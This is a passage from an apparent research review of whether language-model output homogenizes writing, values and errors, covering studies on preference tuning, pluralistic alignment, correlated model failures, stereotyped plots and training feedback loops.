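Sourati and colleagues also tracked the variance in complexity from 2018 in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections, but only the news articles showed an immediate drop. Variance among the abstracts had already been falling for years.

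The researchers then tested whether the share of texts a detector flagged as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the Reddit stories and the abstracts but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each month. This required estimating 41 coefficients from 62 usable months, so the fit could easily be due to chance.

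These trends can't isolate the effect of using a model, because the mix of authors, the topics and the forums' rules may all have changed after 2022. Even if AI caused the decline, the data don't show whether people began to write more alike or wrote as before while others posted stories generated entirely by AI. The rewriting experiment makes an AI effect plausible, but its percentages don't estimate how much writing on these sites has changed.

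In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues used a similar before-and-after design with personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. They hypothesized that models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. If so, a measure of wording such as the complexity score could miss the more important change in ideas, or even suggest the opposite.

### Testing preference tuning and plot with writers

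*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of model, task and users. Apart from Padmakumar and He's experiment, the human studies described here either compared AI help with no help or varied how people used a fully trained assistant, so they can't show which stage of training was responsible for any homogenization.

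A better test would repeat the story experiment with the SFT and DPO checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo 3. It would need about 140 writers per group to detect a difference of d = 0.334 between the checkpoints with the usual 80% power, and about 560 to detect a difference half that size.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity only with embeddings, so researchers would also need to code what goes wrong in each story and how it ends to see whether GPT-4's ideas led people to the same plots. People could do this by hand, since the 293 stories are only eight sentences each.

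## Whether convergence matters for safety and value pluralism

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, by the independent researcher Ian Rios-Sialer, argues that AI safety should treat homogenization as a central concern. It defines a group's diversity as roughly the average rarity of its members and gives three reasons to protect rarity: unusual cases are often the most informative, rare events such as security flaws can decide outcomes, and outputs that represent minorities tend to be rare. Rios-Sialer uses "normativity", a term from queer theory, for the pull toward whatever is already dominant. A base model amplifies the dominant patterns in its training text. Post-training also pulls the model toward behavior that developers consider safe, and unintentionally narrows its other behavior.

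Rios-Sialer warns that people who rely on such models may find it harder to interpret their own experience and imagine alternatives, and that this would eventually lead to a collapse of knowledge and a loss of human influence over culture. Rios-Sialer supports this mostly by citing other work, and the paper's own experiment is about gender in one model's stories. The warning also combines several claims that need separate evidence: that narrower stories go with narrower values, that similar models fail together, that stock plots spread stereotypes, and that model-written text shapes later models and readers.

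### Simulated populations

In theory, preference tuning should narrow both the range of stories a model writes and the range of values it expresses. If tuning turns a modest majority preference among raters into nearly uniform outputs, it should do so whether the raters are choosing between story endings or opinions.

The best-known evidence comes from Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024). *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* tested whether language models could stand in for people in psychology experiments. It used ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and paired each of five preference-tuned models with one that the researchers classed as not preference-tuned. In four of the pairs, the preference judgments used for tuning came from other models instead of people.

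The researchers simulated a population in two ways. First, they asked a model the same question many times, at a temperature of 1.5, 2.0 or the model's default. Second, they put a different text before the question for each simulated respondent: a persona (race, gender, hometown, age and occupation), a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a scrambled sentence.

A population's answers can vary because its members think differently or because each member answers at random. To separate the two, Murthy and colleagues compared how much one respondent's answers vary with how much different respondents' answers vary. In the first task, 150 simulated respondents named the color they associated with each of 199 words, twice. The score for a word is the average over respondents of

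|internal − population| / √2,

where "internal" is the perceived distance between a respondent's two colors and "population" is the distance between different respondents' colors. If someone's two colors for "optimism" are 10 units apart, and different people's colors are 40 apart, that person contributes 30/√2, or about 21.

People scored 15.82 on average in an earlier experiment, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning reduced the score by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with the human average if the regression used the score's own units. At some temperatures, however, the preference-tuned Gemma model was more diverse than the one without preference tuning.

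The formula, as printed, also fails to separate disagreement from randomness. Suppose half the respondents always pick red and half always pick blue, 100 units apart. Each person's two picks match, and picks by different people are 50 apart on average, so the score is 50/√2, or 35. Now suppose everyone picks red or blue at random each time. A person's two picks are either 0 or 100 apart, and both distances differ by 50 from the population average of 50, so the score is still 35. A lower score after tuning could therefore just mean that the answers became less random.

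The second task avoids this problem. Respondents compared ten common animals and ten American politicians, judging, for example, whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A statistical model grouped respondents who judged alike and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and preference tuning reduced the probability by about 0.08 on average. Simulated respondents disagreed with one another at least as often as people did, but they rarely formed groups with consistent judgments. Unlike people, the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

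Random and scrambled sentences raised diversity more than personas did, so giving a model the persona of a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio is a poor way to recover what such people think. Murthy and colleagues suggest in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), a summary of the research, that there may be a trade-off between aligning a model's values and preserving diversity of thought.

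The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. In two of the pairs, the fine-tuned and preference-tuned models come from different developers, so they differ in more than preference tuning. Neither task measures values, since associating fame with gold is not a moral position, and none of the models wrote stories.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can represent many values. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question, where a reasonable answer has either some evidence, though inconclusive, or substantial public support. It has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect a particular viewpoint on request. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

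Varied plots do not guarantee any of these. Suppose 60% of a country's people think adult children should care for aging parents at home, 30% think it depends on the family, and 10% disagree. One model writes 100 stories on the subject, including a heist, a sea voyage and a courtroom drama. In every story, the child who cares for a parent at home turns out to be right, even when the user asks for the opposite view. A second model answers the question directly with the same paragraph each time, which gives all three positions and the reasons for them.

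| | 100 stories with different plots | The same careful answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | no, only one position appears | yes |
| Steerable | no, the moral stays the same on request | not tested |
| Distributional | no, 100% support home care instead of 60% | no, the answers never vary |

The second model is as repetitive as possible and still satisfies the first definition. Because it always lists every position, it can't also match a population's split, a conflict that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. The target for distributional pluralism also depends on which population is chosen. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whose judgments define success, because a country and a subgroup within it may divide differently.

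In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found a shift of this kind in Llama 2. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version 434 short questions on disputed topics, sampling five answers to each. The chat version repeated itself more, with an average word overlap between answers to the same question of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. But the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version presented both sides much more often. The chat version's answers were also about eleven times as long. On 50 other open-ended questions, the content that appeared only in the base model's answers was mostly unhelpful.

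Answers can therefore become more similar to each other while each one becomes more varied. The added variety within an answer is an improvement only when both sides are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, and some "disputed" questions have a well-established answer. The benefit also doesn't carry over easily to fiction, since a story can't sensibly include every possible ending.

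### Do a model's values narrow?

Direct measurements of values give mixed results, and those on distributional pluralism are mostly negative. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international opinion surveys with real populations' answers, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 between the base and finished versions of Llama 2 13B, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B.

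Post-training seems to reduce the range of models' arguments less than the range of their answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how repetitive models' arguments for particular values were before and after post-training. The changes were small, and much smaller than the losses Lake and colleagues reported for answers to a single question.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training at which a model acquires its values. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. SFT changed the answers early and by a large amount, and the changes depended on the data. When they trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38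 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, support for immigration rose by 15 points instead.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference tuning rarely changes a model's values, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually take similar positions. When they built pairs of answers that expressed different values, preference tuning did change the model. Their claim about ordinary data is somewhat too strong, since one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. DPO, a related method, moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate.

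These results weaken the argument that preference tuning is narrowing values, but they don't refute it, because the experiment tracked a model's average stance on each topic, which can stay the same while the answers become more alike. The experiment also suggests that plots and values could narrow for different reasons. If raters favor familiar plots but the answers they compare take the same political position, tuning would change the stories but not the opinions.

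### Shared habits and shared errors

The worry that many systems will fail together predates chatbots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces it to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026)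 reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company.

Taking a vote among several models may therefore help less than it should. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

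Shared errors could also exclude people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% includes both justified rejections and shared mistakes.

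None of this involves stories, so the argument also requires that models with similar creative output make similar errors. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested something close to this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They took 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts from the collection behind the disputed "hivemind" findings and measured how similar each pair of models' answers were. They then compared this similarity with how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, which would make even unrelated models agree.

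Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, had almost no relation to shared errors. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.141 for the model pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for those with the least similar. Shared text patterns, measured with a file compressor, were more closely related to shared errors. A compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two models' answers share patterns if they compress much better together than apart. After adjusting for how often each character occurred, Tieman and Markou found that excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for those with the fewest.

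Two models are not more likely to fail together just because both compare time to a river. Shared habits of phrasing and structure may be a warning sign of shared errors, but the correlation between them is modest, and it doesn't show that making the answers more varied would make the errors more independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a philosophical argument against the whole worry about convergence. If a variety of algorithms is valuable, it argues, they can all be combined into a single ensemble that everyone uses, and this monoculture should perform at least as well as the separate algorithms. But an ensemble improves on its members only when they make different mistakes and the method for combining them can take advantage of those differences. The vote on Colombian law did not meet this condition. The argument is a good objection to valuing separate systems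 for their own sake, but a weaker objection to concern about correlated errors.

### Stereotypes in stock plots

Stock plots come with stock characters and settings, so stories requested for different countries can all be the same tale of local heritage with only superficial details changed. Dhingra distinguishes two harms that can follow: erasure, where a group rarely appears, and stereotyping, where it appears only in fixed roles. More varied plots would not necessarily fix either, since a model could use the same characters in both a heist and a courtroom drama.

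In Rios-Sialer's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. With no indication of gender, the model usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common. Even when the opening referred to a nurse "and his partner", the model occasionally contrived the story so that the nurse was a woman.

Most nurses are women, so the default alone doesn't show that the model exaggerates. Showing that would require comparing its stories with the profession, or with love stories that people write from the same prompt. The twisted openings are better evidence of a stereotype, because the model overrode information it already had. But they come from one older model and one prompt, and without a base version to compare, they show nothing about preference tuning.

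Uniform output isn't always more stereotyped. In Beguš's study of stories about artificial humans, the GPT models' stories had more uniform themes than the crowdworkers' but made the creator a woman more often. Murthy and colleagues found that people associated the word "skin" with light tones, while some models gave a wider range. Post-training can make a model's plots more alike while moving it away from a stereotype, so researchers have to measure uniformity and stereotyping separately.

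### Feedback into later models and readers

Models already train partly on other models' text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as part of a loop in which speakers also adopt the models' vocabulary and alignment narrows the range of concepts. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues, who found that repeated training on generated text gradually removed rare outputs.

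How far such a loop goes depends on how much human writing remains in it. Suppose 60% of human stories end happily. Each new model trains on a mixture of fresh human stories and the previous model's stories, and doubles the odds of a happy ending compared with its training text. The table shows where the process settles.

| Share of model-written stories in the mixture | Happy endings in the training text | Happy endings in the model's stories |
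|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 76% |
| 50% | 72% | 84% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

With a constant supply of human stories, the loop makes the bias worse but never removes sad endings completely. It would eventually remove them if there were no human stories at all. Developers can also filter their data, which could raise or lower these figures.

The calculation assumes that human writers are unaffected. If people who read mostly happy endings begin to write more of them, the 60% rises too, and new human text provides less of a correction. The most serious version of the safety case depends on this step, which has the least evidence. Experiments have found that when people use a model's ideas, their stories become slightly more alike, but there are only preliminary signs that the effect continues after they stop.

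### When sameness is wanted

Making all model output more varied would make some behavior worse. Dhingra sorts requests into four groups, and in two of them, facts and safety, the goal is uniformity. For example, a model should refuse to help build a weapon however the user phrases the request. Even if it refused 99% of the time, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt were independent.

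The goals can still conflict because training for one can affect the others. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models penalize African American English, so trying to make a model safer could also suppress that dialect.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by Jain and colleagues, divides requests more finely, into eight types that call for different kinds of variety. Answers to a mathematics problem should agree on the result but may use different methods, while stories should differ in elements such as plot, genre and point of view. The researchers suggest telling a model which kind of variety to produce instead of just asking for something "different". They also argue that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every task.

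They tested the scheme by having 22 people judge whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Across 105 pairs, language models given the type of request matched the human judgments better than embeddings did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 compared with 0.78. For creative writing, the three models had no consistent advantage, with correlations of 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87 compared with 0.79 for embeddings. This comparison used only 15 pairs, but it suggests that knowing stories should vary in plot is easier than judging whether they do.

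Readers' preferences are another reason for caution. A model judge almost always chose the finished Olmo 3 models' stories over the base model's, and people gave higher ratings to stories that began with GPT-4's ideas. Nearly everyone who wants a story would be worse off if restoring a base model's variety also brought back its incoherence. But these are judgments of single stories, while the concerns about stereotypes and feedback are about the combined effect of thousands.

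### Testing the link between plots and values

No one has tested whether the models whose plots converge most also converge most in their values. Without that test, repetitive fiction can't serve as a warning sign of narrow values.

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of stories and of answers to contested questions from the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, and it fell for both. However, embedding distance does not identify plots or opinions, and all the checkpoints descend from one base model. SFT could have reduced the variety of stories and of answers independently.

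*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from several model families. It compares base and finished versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with many valid answers and on surveys of human opinion. Given a description of the task and three examples, the base models produced an average of 44 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, while the finished models produced 21. The average divergence from human and other target distributions was 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the finished models. The finished models were also worse at adapting to examples of a particular person's views or preferences.

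The differences between families fit the proposed link. Without examples, the finished Llama produced about 24 distinct valid answers, while Gemma and Qwen produced five or six. Llama also stayed closest to people's answers on the international opinion survey, with a divergence of 0.163 compared with about 0.27 for the other two. But three families are far too few to establish a correlation, and the tasks did not involve plots.

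*Spectrum Tuning* also describes a training method that improved both results, raising the number of distinct valid answers to 49 and lowering the divergence to 0.069. The training data included both human opinions and collections of varied texts, so this doesn't show that training for one kind of variety also produces the other.

*Is the Judge Its Twin* found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their taste as judges. A model's plots and its stated values could also change separately.

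A direct test would collect stories and answers to contested questions from the same models, then code the plots and the positions separately. About 30 independently trained models would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 between variety in plots and variety in positions with the usual 80% power. Checkpoints from one family would not count as independent, and the analysis would have to control for general repetitiveness, which could lower both kinds of variety. Researchers could also train a model only to vary its plots, with no new data about opinions, and check whether its answers about values became more varied too.
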